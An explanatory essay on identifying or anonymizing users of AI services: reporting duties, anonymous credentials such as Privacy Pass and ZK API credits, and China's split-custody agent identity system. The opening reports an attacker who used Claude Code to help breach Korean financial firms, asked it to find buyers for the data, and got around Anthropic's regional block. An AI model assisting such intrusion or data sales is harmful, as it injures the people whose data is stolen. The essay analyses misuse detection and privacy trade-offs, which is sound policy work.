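In September 2026 an attacker stole data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms. He used ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool from China, along with commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where he could sell the data. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced him through folders he had mistakenly left open on the internet. They contained his AI chat histories, the settings for his hacking tool and a request for a CV that listed the results of the attack. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that he may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province.

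Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the man wasn't hiding. The argument holds for him, but a more careful attacker would not have left the folders open, and police rarely learn much about attackers they never catch. CrowdStrike's conclusion also falls short of an identification, since "moderate confidence" about a person in another country is not enough to prosecute anyone. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so if CrowdStrike is right, the man had already got around one restriction on who can use it. He might have got around an identity check too, perhaps with a borrowed passport.

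The chat histories in this case described the attack, the attempt to sell the data and the man's career plans. A company with access to them could have noticed the crime as it happened and cut him off without knowing his name.

### A duty to report users

If American companies find apparent child sexual abuse material on their services, federal law already requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic sent 15,079.

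This duty works better than a duty to report planned violence probably would. Software that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images produced 84% of Anthropic's reports. A match leaves little room for doubt, and possessing the image is itself a crime. Writing a threat in a chat is usually legal, and someone has to guess whether the writer means it. The law also does not require companies to search for the material. If it did, courts might treat the company as an arm of the government and require a warrant for its searches, and offenders could then get the evidence thrown out. A duty to scan all conversations for violent plans would have the same problem.

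The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about their models' dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Based on the description in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill does not appear to require developers to name anyone, though a user's crime might count as a safety incident, depending on the thresholds Commerce set.

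Anthropic has accepted a vaguer duty. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to "report any malicious activity to the US government". If this includes users' activity, the duty resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions, but it comes from a private agreement with no published definition of "malicious".

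Canada has gone furthest since the shooting, but it has not yet imposed a duty to report users either. The government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) in June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Each company would have to tell a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications it made and which agencies it notified. The phrase "if any" means a company could have no criteria. The bill would also let the government require further measures by regulation for users who express such intentions, and this power may be wide enough to include a duty to report them.

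British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked for "clear, enforceable expectations" on reporting credible threats. In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported. Several victims and their families have sued as well. Sharma also asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026).

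The province's privacy commissioner is trying to find out what ChatGPT and the shooter said to each other. OpenAI did not provide the records when the commissioner first asked in February, and it has gone to court to challenge a September order, as The Canadian Press reported in October. Until the conversations come out through those records or the lawsuits, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable decision.

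In the weeks after the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in a newspaper column, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, that companies should be more open about their decisions instead of reporting more people. The experience of banks supports him, since a company that is penalized for missing a killer but not for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist, will report harmless users. The police would then have to find the serious cases among thousands of others. People with violent thoughts might also stop telling a chatbot about them, and so never reach the crisis service the bill would offer them.

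The case for a duty to report is that a company has reasons to stay quiet, since each referral shows the public that its product attracts dangerous people. A legal standard would also take the final decision away from executives. But its effect would depend on the wording. A duty to report "credible and imminent" plans would have changed nothing in June 2025, because OpenAI's reviewers had applied that test to the Tumbler Ridge account and decided the account did not meet it. Bill C-34 uses a much lower standard for the cases companies must count: "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. A duty based on those words would probably have covered the account, along with a very large number of people who will never hurt anyone.

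Publishing the counts first, as the bill would require, is better. The counts would show how many people companies already report, and the police could say how many of them turned out to be dangerous. By early December 2026 the bill had reached the Commons heritage committee, where members were expected to amend it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

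## Credentials that identify users only when a rule is broken

In the schemes described so far, a judge, a bank's analyst, an AI company's reviewer or a cryptographic opener decides when to name a user. Cryptographers have also designed credentials with no opener. The user keeps the only secret that links her requests to her, and breaking the rule reveals it. A milder kind of credential stops working when she breaks the rule, without revealing who she is. Neither kind gives the company the name of a user who has kept to the rules, so the credential gives it no name to hand over even if the police bring a warrant.

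### Electronic cash

The idea comes from digital money. A digital coin is a string of bits, so its owner can copy it and spend it twice. Shops could prevent this by checking every coin with the bank during the sale, but that was expensive in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, presented at a conference in 1988 and published in 1990) described a coin that shops could accept without contacting the bank. If the customer spends the coin once, nobody can trace it to her account, however much computing power they have, but if she spends it twice, the bank can almost certainly work out her account number.

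The coin hides the account number in many pairs of strings. Suppose the number is 1001 in binary. The customer's computer picks a random string, say 0111, and combines it with the account number by exclusive-or, the operation that joined the two halves of a Clipper key, to get 1110. Either string alone reveals nothing about the account number, but combining the two gives 1001 again.

Suppose a coin contains 20 such pairs, each with its own random string. When the customer pays, the shop randomly picks one string from each pair, and she reveals only those. If she spends the coin again, the second shop makes its own random choices. The chance that both shops pick the same string from every pair is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Otherwise, once both shops have deposited the coin, the bank has both strings of at least one pair and can combine them.

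The bank has to sign the coin without seeing it, or it could recognize the coin later. The customer prepares 40 disguised pairs, and the bank chooses 20 at random for her to open. After checking that those 20 contain her account number, the bank signs the other 20 unopened. This check would almost certainly catch a customer who had faked many of the pairs.

Chaum and colleagues also considered a bank that wants to frame a customer. The bank knows her account number, so it could invent both strings of a pair and accuse her of spending a coin twice. To prevent this, she puts extra secret values in each pair and signs a scrambled version of them when she withdraws the coin. The bank sees half of these values during its check, so it must produce more than half to prove that she cheated.

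### One point on a line

Newer designs use a straight line instead of pairs of strings. Each user has a secret number k. For each time period, her device computes another number, a, from k and the period. When she sends a request, the device turns her message into a number x and sends the service x and

y = k + a·x.

This gives the service one point on a line. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, the secret k is 42 and the slope a is 17. For a request with x = 3, y is 42 + 51 = 93, so the service receives the point (3, 93). Like a single share in the two-of-three opening described earlier, one point reveals nothing about the secret, because every value of k fits it with some slope. If k were 0, the slope would be 31, and if k were 1, it would be 98.

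If she sends a second request in the same period with x = 10, then y is 42 + 170 = 212, which leaves 10 after division by 101. The service now has (3, 93) and (10, 10), and can find the secret:

1. Between the two points, x rises by 7 and y changes by 10 − 93 = −83, which equals 18 modulo 101.
2. The slope is 18 ÷ 7. Dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves 1. The slope is 18 × 29 = 522, which leaves 17.
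3. The secret is 93 − 17 × 3 = 42.

The slope changes in the next period, so a new point lies on a different line and can't be combined with an earlier one to identify the user. A service that wants to allow five requests per period can use a curve that takes six points to determine. The user gives the service one point with each request, whereas in the two-of-three opening a dealer gave the points to custodians.

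The device also sends a nullifier, a number computed from the slope that otherwise looks random. Any two requests on the same line have the same nullifier, so the service can tell which points belong together. A zero-knowledge proof shows that k belongs to a registered user and that she computed y correctly. Without the proof, she could send a random number instead of y. If a bad connection makes her device send the same message twice, both copies contain the same point, so she reveals nothing new.

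If the service bound k to a checked passport at registration, it can use k to find the user's name. If it bound k only to a deposit, it may be able to keep the money without learning who she is.

### Tokens that run out

A chatbot company sees every request as it arrives, so it can refuse a used token immediately and doesn't need to deter reuse by threatening to identify the user. Privacy Pass, a protocol from 2018, works this way. It originally spared users of Tor, an anonymity network, from repeatedly solving puzzles to prove they were human.

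In a blind signature scheme, the user's device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, which signs it without seeing the original. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. To make a request, the device sends the number and the signature, and the service checks that the signature is valid and the number hasn't been used before, so each signed number works for only one request. A user could log in, buy 100 signed numbers and later send 100 requests that the company can't link to her purchase or to each other.

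Privacy Pass is widely used. The internet company Cloudflare reports in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that it handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Mozilla's *PACT* lists the search engine Kagi, Google's Chrome browser and Apple among the users of Privacy Pass. Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that answer AI requests from its devices. A device first gets one token that entitles it to others, then receives one-time tokens for its requests, as Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues explain in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026).

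Meta has a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes anonymous credentials that show only that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. In Incognito Chat with Meta's AI, each token works a limited number of times, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Apple and Meta run these services for people who already use their devices or apps. OpenAI and Anthropic still link prompts to an account in their ordinary paid chatbots.

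Obtaining tokens one at a time is inefficient for heavy users. Two newer designs, still drafts in 2025, cover many requests with a single issuance. An anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) lets the device produce up to a fixed number of unlinkable proofs. An anonymous credit token (ACT) contains a hidden balance. After each request, the service returns a new credential with a lower balance, without learning what the balance is.

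Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) includes measurements of all of these. Adding up the cost of issuing and checking gives these totals for 1,000 requests:

| Method | Server time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA blind signatures | 2.7 seconds | 0.8 MB |
| Privacy Pass with a faster method that needs the issuer's key to check tokens | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 MB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 0.29 MB |
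| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB |

The slowest takes less than three milliseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a large model takes to write an answer. The newer credentials avoid most of the work of issuing but require more work at every request, so their main advantage is that they can do things simple tokens can't.

### Banning a user without a name

An issuer can't revoke a single user's Privacy Pass tokens or ARC credential once it has issued them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, uses ARC to let AI agents into websites and states that it does not support deny lists or audits of behavior. ACT allows bans because the user needs a new credential after every request. The service can lock her out by refusing to return one, without learning who she is. This design also limits her to one request at a time.

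A blocklistable credential lets a service ban a user after it discovers abuse. At each login, the device leaves a different ticket computed from the user's secret. If the service later finds that a login was abusive, it adds that ticket to a public list. Everyone who logs in after that must prove in zero knowledge that their secret did not produce any ticket on the list. The banned user can't prove this, and other users reveal nothing about themselves. The proofs get longer as the list grows. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) sketches a more compact version in which a coordinator publishes short fingerprints of an allow list and a block list, and users prove that they are on the first and not on the second. The coordinator has to know which registration to block, though, so this version needs some other way to trace abuse to a registration.

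None of this stops a banned user from getting a second credential. Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, address this by limiting each person to one credential per issuer. The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one. At each website, the holder appears under a pseudonym computed from her secret and the site's name. The site can recognize her when she returns, so a ban lasts, but two sites can't match their records. This is close to what an AI company needs to keep out a returning offender. However, the company could link all her conversations through her pseudonym, and she could still rent her credential to someone else.

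Mozilla, working with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others, has proposed a design called PACT that relies on many issuers instead of one. Any website that knows something hard to fake about a user, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, can give her browser an endorsement. She exchanges it at another site for a credential with an adjustable balance. The second site learns only that one of the issuers it trusts has endorsed her. Mozilla concedes that because the second site can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, it must give all newcomers the same access, in practice the amount it would give someone with the weakest endorsement. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported that the partners had not announced a deployment date.

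Cloudflare also warns about how such systems could expand. A site that now requires proof that a visitor solved a puzzle could later require proof that she owns an approved device. The cryptography would keep her anonymous in both cases, but people without an approved device would be shut out.

### Paying for a model anonymously

Some small projects already sell anonymous access to commercial models. In *oa-chat*, an open-source chat program from The Open Anonymity Project, the user exchanges a blind-signed ticket for a temporary key at the start of each session. The model's provider can link prompts within a session but not between sessions. LLM-Tor sells blind-signed credits that users redeem over the Tor network. *STAR* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to limit anonymous users' requests, and gives asking an AI about health as an example use.

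Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed a more ambitious system based on the line. The user deposits money on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that can also hold money under fixed rules. She gets numbered tickets, each with its own slope. If she uses one ticket for two different requests, anyone who has both points can compute her secret and take the deposit.

The cost of an AI answer is unknown until the model has finished, so each ticket reserves the maximum price and the provider refunds the rest. With i as the ticket's number, starting from 0, the user proves in zero knowledge that

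(i + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far.

With a $100 deposit and a maximum price of $5 per request, a user can use 20 tickets before any refund arrives. If each request costs one cent, she gets $4.99 back each time, and the 20 refunds let her use 19 more tickets. If she waits for refunds whenever she runs out of tickets, the deposit lasts for about 9,500 requests.

Refunds make it harder to protect users' privacy. A revised version of the proposal kept an encrypted running total of each user's refunds, but the user had to send the provider the same encrypted total that the provider had just signed. A reader of the proposal showed by simulation that the provider could use this repeated value to link all of a user's requests, even though the proof was correct. Crapis then changed the design so that the user's device disguises the encrypted total again before each use.

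The deposit is also public. Exchanges check their customers' identities, so the deposit may lead to the user's name. If a new anonymous user appears a few minutes later, the timing may link that user to the deposit. Another reader pointed out that a user could cheat the provider by making nine requests and then deliberately exposing her own secret, to recover her deposit before the provider collected its fee. Freezing the deposit for a while would give the provider time to object.

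One developer has built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but it leaves out the rate limit and the loss of the deposit. Some readers doubted that a paid service needs either, because a provider that earns money on every request has little reason to worry about a customer who sends many.

### Rules that a machine can check

Reusing a ticket is easy to punish automatically because a calculation can detect it. That doesn't work for a plan to build a weapon, because a student and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin.

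Crapis and Buterin deal with this by adding a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if it decides a request broke its policies. The provider can't keep this money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. Each penalty goes on the public ledger, with optional evidence, so outsiders can see how often the provider imposes one. This is a sensible incentive, but it again puts someone in charge of judging users, this time with the power to fine them instead of naming them. A user who disputes a penalty may have to give up her anonymity.

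The proposal also doesn't explain how the ledger would find the right deposit. The provider submits the nullifier of the offending request, but a nullifier is designed so that nobody can trace it to a deposit. A blocklist could solve this if users had to prove, before withdrawing their second deposit, that none of the penalized requests was theirs.

### What the text gives away

Anonymous payment doesn't hide what the user types. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to customers whose earlier chats it had on file. They used about 4,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents and about 172,000 chats with OpenAI's models, and treated the most recent quarter of each set as anonymous. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents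 its meaning, and the simplest attack assigned each anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar earlier one.

The attacks correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of known programmers and up to about 10% of known chat users. At that setting, they also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not on file. Random guessing identified at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the chat users. Software that removed names and made the writing style more uniform made little difference, since a single matched conversation is enough to identify a user.

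The result for programmers is alarming but rests on about 30 people, who often return to the same project. The result for chat users is much weaker than it sounds. If known and unknown users were equally common, at least half of the attack's matches would be wrong. That might be accurate enough for advertising or for choosing whom to investigate, but not for accusing anyone.

In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, an engineer who had worked on AI servers noted that, besides prompts, providers see the length and timing of each answer, which could be enough to group one user's requests. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes at fixed prices, so that many requests look the same. He estimated the waste at 20–40%, but another participant objected that the cost of requests varies far too much for that.

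The designers accept that the protection is partial. In Brave's podcast *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Ken Liu of the Open Anonymity Project distinguished two kinds of sensitive prompt. A question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto is sensitive only if the company knows who is asking, and removing the account solves that. A CV followed by an hour of therapy identifies the user even without an account. For prompts like the second, Liu wants a model on the user's own device to answer what it can and decide what to send elsewhere. A participant in *ZK API Usage Credits* similarly argued that if a provider links 80% of someone's requests, the other 20% can still be anonymous. This is a fair defense for someone who asks scattered questions, but it is of little use to a programmer who works on one project all day.

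### Misuse that appears only over time

Some misuse is visible only when a company compares many requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns to copy Claude partly through connections between accounts, and OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account more than once. If every request had arrived under a fresh token, the companies would have seen unconnected requests, each of which might have seemed harmless.

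Cloudflare admits that banning someone over a single request is risky, since attacks often become apparent only across many requests. Its answer is to use the hidden balance in ACT as a simple memory. Suppose a user starts with 100 credits, an ordinary request uses 1 and a suspicious one uses 25. Four suspicious requests use up her credits, even if weeks apart, and the service never learns that they came from the same person. In a more elaborate design, the service can also publish a verdict on an old request, and the user's device must apply it to her hidden record before she can log in again.

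Both methods work only if each request looks suspicious by itself. A person who splits a dangerous project into 50 innocent-looking questions would use 50 credits, the same as someone with 50 unrelated questions. Her balance shows how many credits she has used but not what she asked, which is what an investigator would want to know.

### Lost keys and restored backups

An honest user can also break the rule by accident. Suppose she has used tickets 0 to 54 when her phone fails, and she restores a backup from the day before, when the next ticket was 40. Her new phone then uses ticket 40 for a different message, which gives the provider two points on the same line, just as if she had tried to cheat. A thief who copies her key can cause this deliberately, and she loses the deposit.

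A user whose secret is exposed could lose much more than her deposit. In Crapis and Buterin's design, a public formula computes every nullifier from the secret and the ticket's number, so anyone who learns the secret can compute them all. The provider could then pick out every request she has made and link them to her deposit. Chaum and colleagues' basic coin exposes less, because spending one coin twice reveals the account number but does not make her other coins traceable. They also offered a variant that lets the bank recognize a cheat's other coins, so that shops can refuse them, but its privacy guarantee is weaker.

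Crapis and Buterin do not discuss backups. Slopes that change with each time period would help, because a backup from last week could not repeat a ticket from today. The user could also skip ahead to a higher ticket number after restoring, but under their formula each skipped ticket uses up credit. If the provider is online, the device could check whether a ticket is unused before sending a point on its line, and move on to the next ticket if it isn't, without exposing anything.

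## China's split-custody identity system for AI agents

With some of the credentials in the previous section, nobody can identify a user who follows the rules. China has built an identity system for AI agents that lets the state identify users but tries to prevent businesses from doing so. Yifan He and three colleagues described it in July 2026, before its planned launch, and their paper is almost the only source on how it works. All four work for organizations involved in the system. He founded and runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop it and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The others work for three state bodies: the State Information Center, which owns most of the joint venture, the registry that runs China's .cn internet domain, and the office that manages registration data on Chinese organizations. The four authors are unusually frank about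 the system's weaknesses, but outsiders can't inspect it.

The design is called split-knowledge binding because one agency holds people's identities and another holds the list of their agents. Each agency can read its own records, whereas half of a Clipper key was meaningless without the other half.

### Registering a person and an agent

Suppose Lin sells furniture online and wants an agent to order stock from suppliers. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the national online identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police. The service checks her identity, including her face, and sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but never her name. The Center gets the same number whenever Lin uses its app, but any other organization would get a different one, so organizations can't match their records by comparing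 numbers.

Lin then installs the Center's connector software on the computer where her agent runs. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The Center records the public key next to her reference number and issues a credential, which confirms that a verified person is behind the agent but contains neither her name nor the number. The .cn registry gives the agent an address that looks like an email address, so that others can find it. If Lin adds another agent, she registers a new key but does not repeat the identity check. For a company, the system checks official registration data, which is mostly public.

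The identity service is older than the agent system and has much wider uses. Six government bodies set its rules in *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025. Applying for a digital ID is voluntary. A website that accepts the ID may not also demand the user's name unless a law requires it or the user agrees. It must also treat people who verify themselves in other ways equally. If a website must check an identity but need not keep the details, it receives only the result of the check.

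A year later the Ministry of Public Security reported that 40 million people had a digital ID, about 3% of the population, and that the service had verified identities 280 million times. More than 530 apps and websites had connected to it, including WeChat and Taobao. By then 25 laws, rules and policy documents mentioned the service. Activists had criticized the service as an extension of government control (Lemos, 2025, *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*).

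### A fresh proof for each call

When Lin's agent orders from a supplier that requires verification, it uses the credential to generate a new proof. The supplier's software checks the proof, which shows that a verified person is behind the agent but not who that person is. The supplier keeps the proof as evidence. The agent can also sign its messages, which ties it to the exact wording of an order. Because every call needs a new proof, the Center can cut an agent off at its next call by revoking its credential.

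Calls made with fresh proofs can still be linked, unlike calls made with blind-signed tokens, because the agent has the same address everywhere. A supplier can recognize the agent when it returns, and several suppliers could combine their records into a history of its activity. That history contains no name, but its contents may identify the owner. He et al. mention an agent that books one household's appointments. Lin's suppliers also need to know where to deliver the furniture, so they will probably learn who she is without the identity system.

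### Tracing the agent's owner

Suppose the agent orders 40 sofas and nobody pays for them. If the supplier can't identify Lin from the delivery, it has to persuade the police or a court to start a trace, which has two steps:

1. The authority demands that the Center look up the agent and hand over the reference number.
2. The authority takes the number to the Ministry of Public Security, which looks up the name.

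| Party | What it knows in ordinary use | What it learns from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The agent's address and its dealings with that supplier | Nothing, unless the authority shares the name |
| .cn registry | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Nothing |
| State Information Center | The reference number and every agent registered under it | Which agent interests the authority |
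| Ministry of Public Security | Lin's name and the reference number | That the authority wants her name, but not which agent led to her |
| Tracing authority | Whatever the supplier has told it | The agent, the number and the name |

Nobody tells Lin that she has been identified. He et al. explain that neither agency would know that anyone had identified a person, so only the authority could notify her. That is hard to accept in the ministry's case, because it has to look up her name to answer the request.

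No technical control blocks an improper request. The law and the agencies' own policies require them to refuse it. The authors acknowledge that a threshold opening would resist abuse better, but say it would have required rebuilding the ministry's identity service.

Each agency can log its own step, but no inspector can check a whole trace, because matching the two logs would give the inspector both halves of the link. The authors see this as a partial conflict between privacy and auditing. Cryptography could ease the conflict, perhaps with proofs like those Frankle and colleagues designed for secret court records.

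### What the split leaves exposed

Both agencies serve the same state, so an authority that can compel both to hand over their complete databases could match the reference numbers and identify the owner of every registered agent at once. He et al. acknowledge that only the law prevents this.

The choice of custodians weakens the split further, because in a criminal case the investigators may work for the ministry that holds the names. They would then need only one outside agency to cooperate, the State Information Center, which belongs to China's economic planning commission.

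Even without knowing Lin's name, the Center can see all of her agents under one number, and a single answer from the ministry would link her identity to all of them. The paper considers giving each agent a separate number, which would prevent this but would also complicate tracing and make it harder to cut off all of one person's agents.

The power to cut people off is a further risk. A supplier can block one of Lin's agents, but it can't recognize her when she registers another. The Center can use the reference number to disable all of her agents without anyone learning who she is. It is supposed to do so only when an authorized government agency formally asks, but its software would let it act alone. The authors admit that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal.

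The easiest way around the system is to use front people. A fraudster could pay a student to pass the identity check once and then register any number of agents under the student's number. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people. Requiring a new check for each agent would make this more expensive, but it would also inconvenience honest users.

An agent can start helpers, called sub-agents, that share its key. If a sub-agent orders the sofas, the records can't show whether it or the main agent placed the order. Either way, the order can be traced to Lin, but it is harder to work out what went wrong and whether she could have prevented it.

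### Did it launch?

He and colleagues expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. Neither the agencies nor the press appears to have announced one by early December, though the system could have started quietly. Nobody outside the project appears to have assessed it. The researchers promised to report how many agents people register, how much misuse occurs and how often authorities trace an owner, but some figures are government data that they may have to round or withhold. They also warned that a count of zero traces could mean that the system deters misuse, or only that few people use it.

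Other Chinese institutions have started giving agents identities through separate projects. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China published its first national standards for connecting agents in June 2026. The following month, officials issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes under those standards, CCTV News reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

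The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has its own identity network, which registers and verifies agents and helps them find each other. The academy began a trial in Beijing and added Xiamen on 18 September, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, a Xiamen Daily report. By 9 October, outside companies and developers could apply to join, Securities Times reported. The published descriptions don't mention splitting the owner's identity between two agencies.

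Registration with the State Information Center is voluntary for now, and services may accept agents without its credential. But if most important services required one, people would have little choice but to register. In May three government bodies, including the commission that oversees the Center, issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines discuss agent registration platforms and digital identities for agents, as the newsletter Geopolitechs noted. They also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to a translation published by the newsletter Sinocism.

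The industry ministry went further on 6 November, according to Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026), an article on an AI news site. Phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents must pass new tests before going on sale. The headline calls identity codes for these agents compulsory, but the text says only that agents "should" have one. Winzheng describes codes that identify the agent's version and maker rather than its user, so they could help a regulator recall a faulty product but wouldn't help the sofa supplier find Lin.

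### Does the argument for escrow hold in China?

He and colleagues don't claim that their design suits every country. They consider escrow with the state appropriate if three conditions hold:

- The agents' actions have legal consequences.
- Private companies threaten the people who run agents more than the state does.
- Courts effectively constrain the authority that carries out traces.

If the courts can't do this, the paper advises against using escrow, however badly companies behave. It does not assess whether China meets the conditions, because that is a legal question outside the authors' expertise.

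Agents that buy goods and sign contracts clearly meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on the person using them. Lin may worry most about a sales platform that learns what she pays her suppliers and starts competing with her. A journalist whose agent collects documents about local officials has more reason to fear the state. Both would use the same system, so the test needs one answer for the whole country.

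China does not meet the third condition, so by the paper's test it should not deploy the system. Chinese police can generally authorize their own searches without asking a judge, and the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Lin could hardly challenge a trace in court, because nobody would tell her about it.

The best reply is that Chinese users have little anonymity from the state to lose. Real-name rules already tie phone numbers and many online accounts to identity documents, and the companies hold part of that data. A credential that hides names from businesses would give them less information and tell the police little they couldn't already find out. This argument is reasonable for names but weaker for the Center's list of each person's agents and its power to switch them all off, because both would be new.

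The test also favors escrow in countries that need the split least. Where judges refuse improper requests, a single agency that requires a warrant might protect people from the state almost as well. The split would still help against thieves and corrupt employees, since someone who copied the Center's database would get agents without names, while an ordinary company's customer file contains both.

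### Named sponsors and the European wallet

Companies that sell identity software for agents mostly take the opposite approach. Okta and Ping Identity, for example, want every agent to have a named sponsor, either a person or an organization, and a continuous record of what it does. "Know your agent" proposals, such as one by Birch and Hoffart (2025), would publish an agent's owner and track record so that strangers can decide whether to deal with it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses what these measures would mean for privacy and the concentration of power.

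With a named sponsor, the sofa supplier would know whom to sue and could refuse all of Lin's agents, including new ones. But Lin's name would reach many of the businesses her agents dealt with, and any of them could leak or sell it. Named sponsors seem a good default for business agents, because a company that already trades under its own name loses little by this, while a private individual has more to lose.

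The European Union's digital identity wallet lets people keep official credentials on a phone and choose which details to show. For example, a user could prove that she is an adult without giving her name. He et al. raise three objections to using this model for agents. The user can choose to reveal nothing, an agent that makes thousands of decisions can't ask her about each one, and the authorities have no built-in way to identify an owner who won't cooperate.

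The objection that a user can reveal nothing is overstated, because a supplier can refuse to deal with anyone who won't give a name. It also applies to the Chinese system, where registration is voluntary and a service may accept an agent with no credential. The objection that users would face thousands of decisions is stronger, though Lin could set rules in advance, such as giving her name only for orders above a certain value. The wallet has no built-in way to trace a user, which is a serious gap if a supplier needs to find someone who disappears, but is the wallet's main attraction for people who fear their government.

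The wallet also has a privacy flaw. EU law forbids credential issuers from tracking how people use their credentials without permission. But He and colleagues point out that the current technical design includes the same issuer signature every time a user shows a credential. If a shop passed that signature back to the issuer, the issuer could recognize the user. As developers of a rival system, the researchers have an interest in finding such flaws, but this one is simple enough to see without trusting them.

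| | China's split custody | Named sponsor | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can name the owner | An authority that compels both agencies | The identity provider and often the businesses the agent deals with | Whoever the user has told, and the issuer if a shop cooperates |
| How a victim gets the name | Through the police or a court | From its own records or the provider | From its own records, if the user disclosed it |
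| Can a business ban the person? | No, only the agent | Yes | Only if it demanded an identifying detail |
| Main danger | A state that controls both custodians | Companies that collect, sell or leak names | Owners who disclose too little to be found |

Agents also trade across borders, but other countries don't automatically recognize their Chinese registrations. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse trace requests from countries without them, and that trade between agents will split into the same two groups. If Lin's supplier were in Germany, it would have to ask the Chinese authorities to find her. With a named sponsor, the supplier would know whom to pursue, but it might still have to sue in China.
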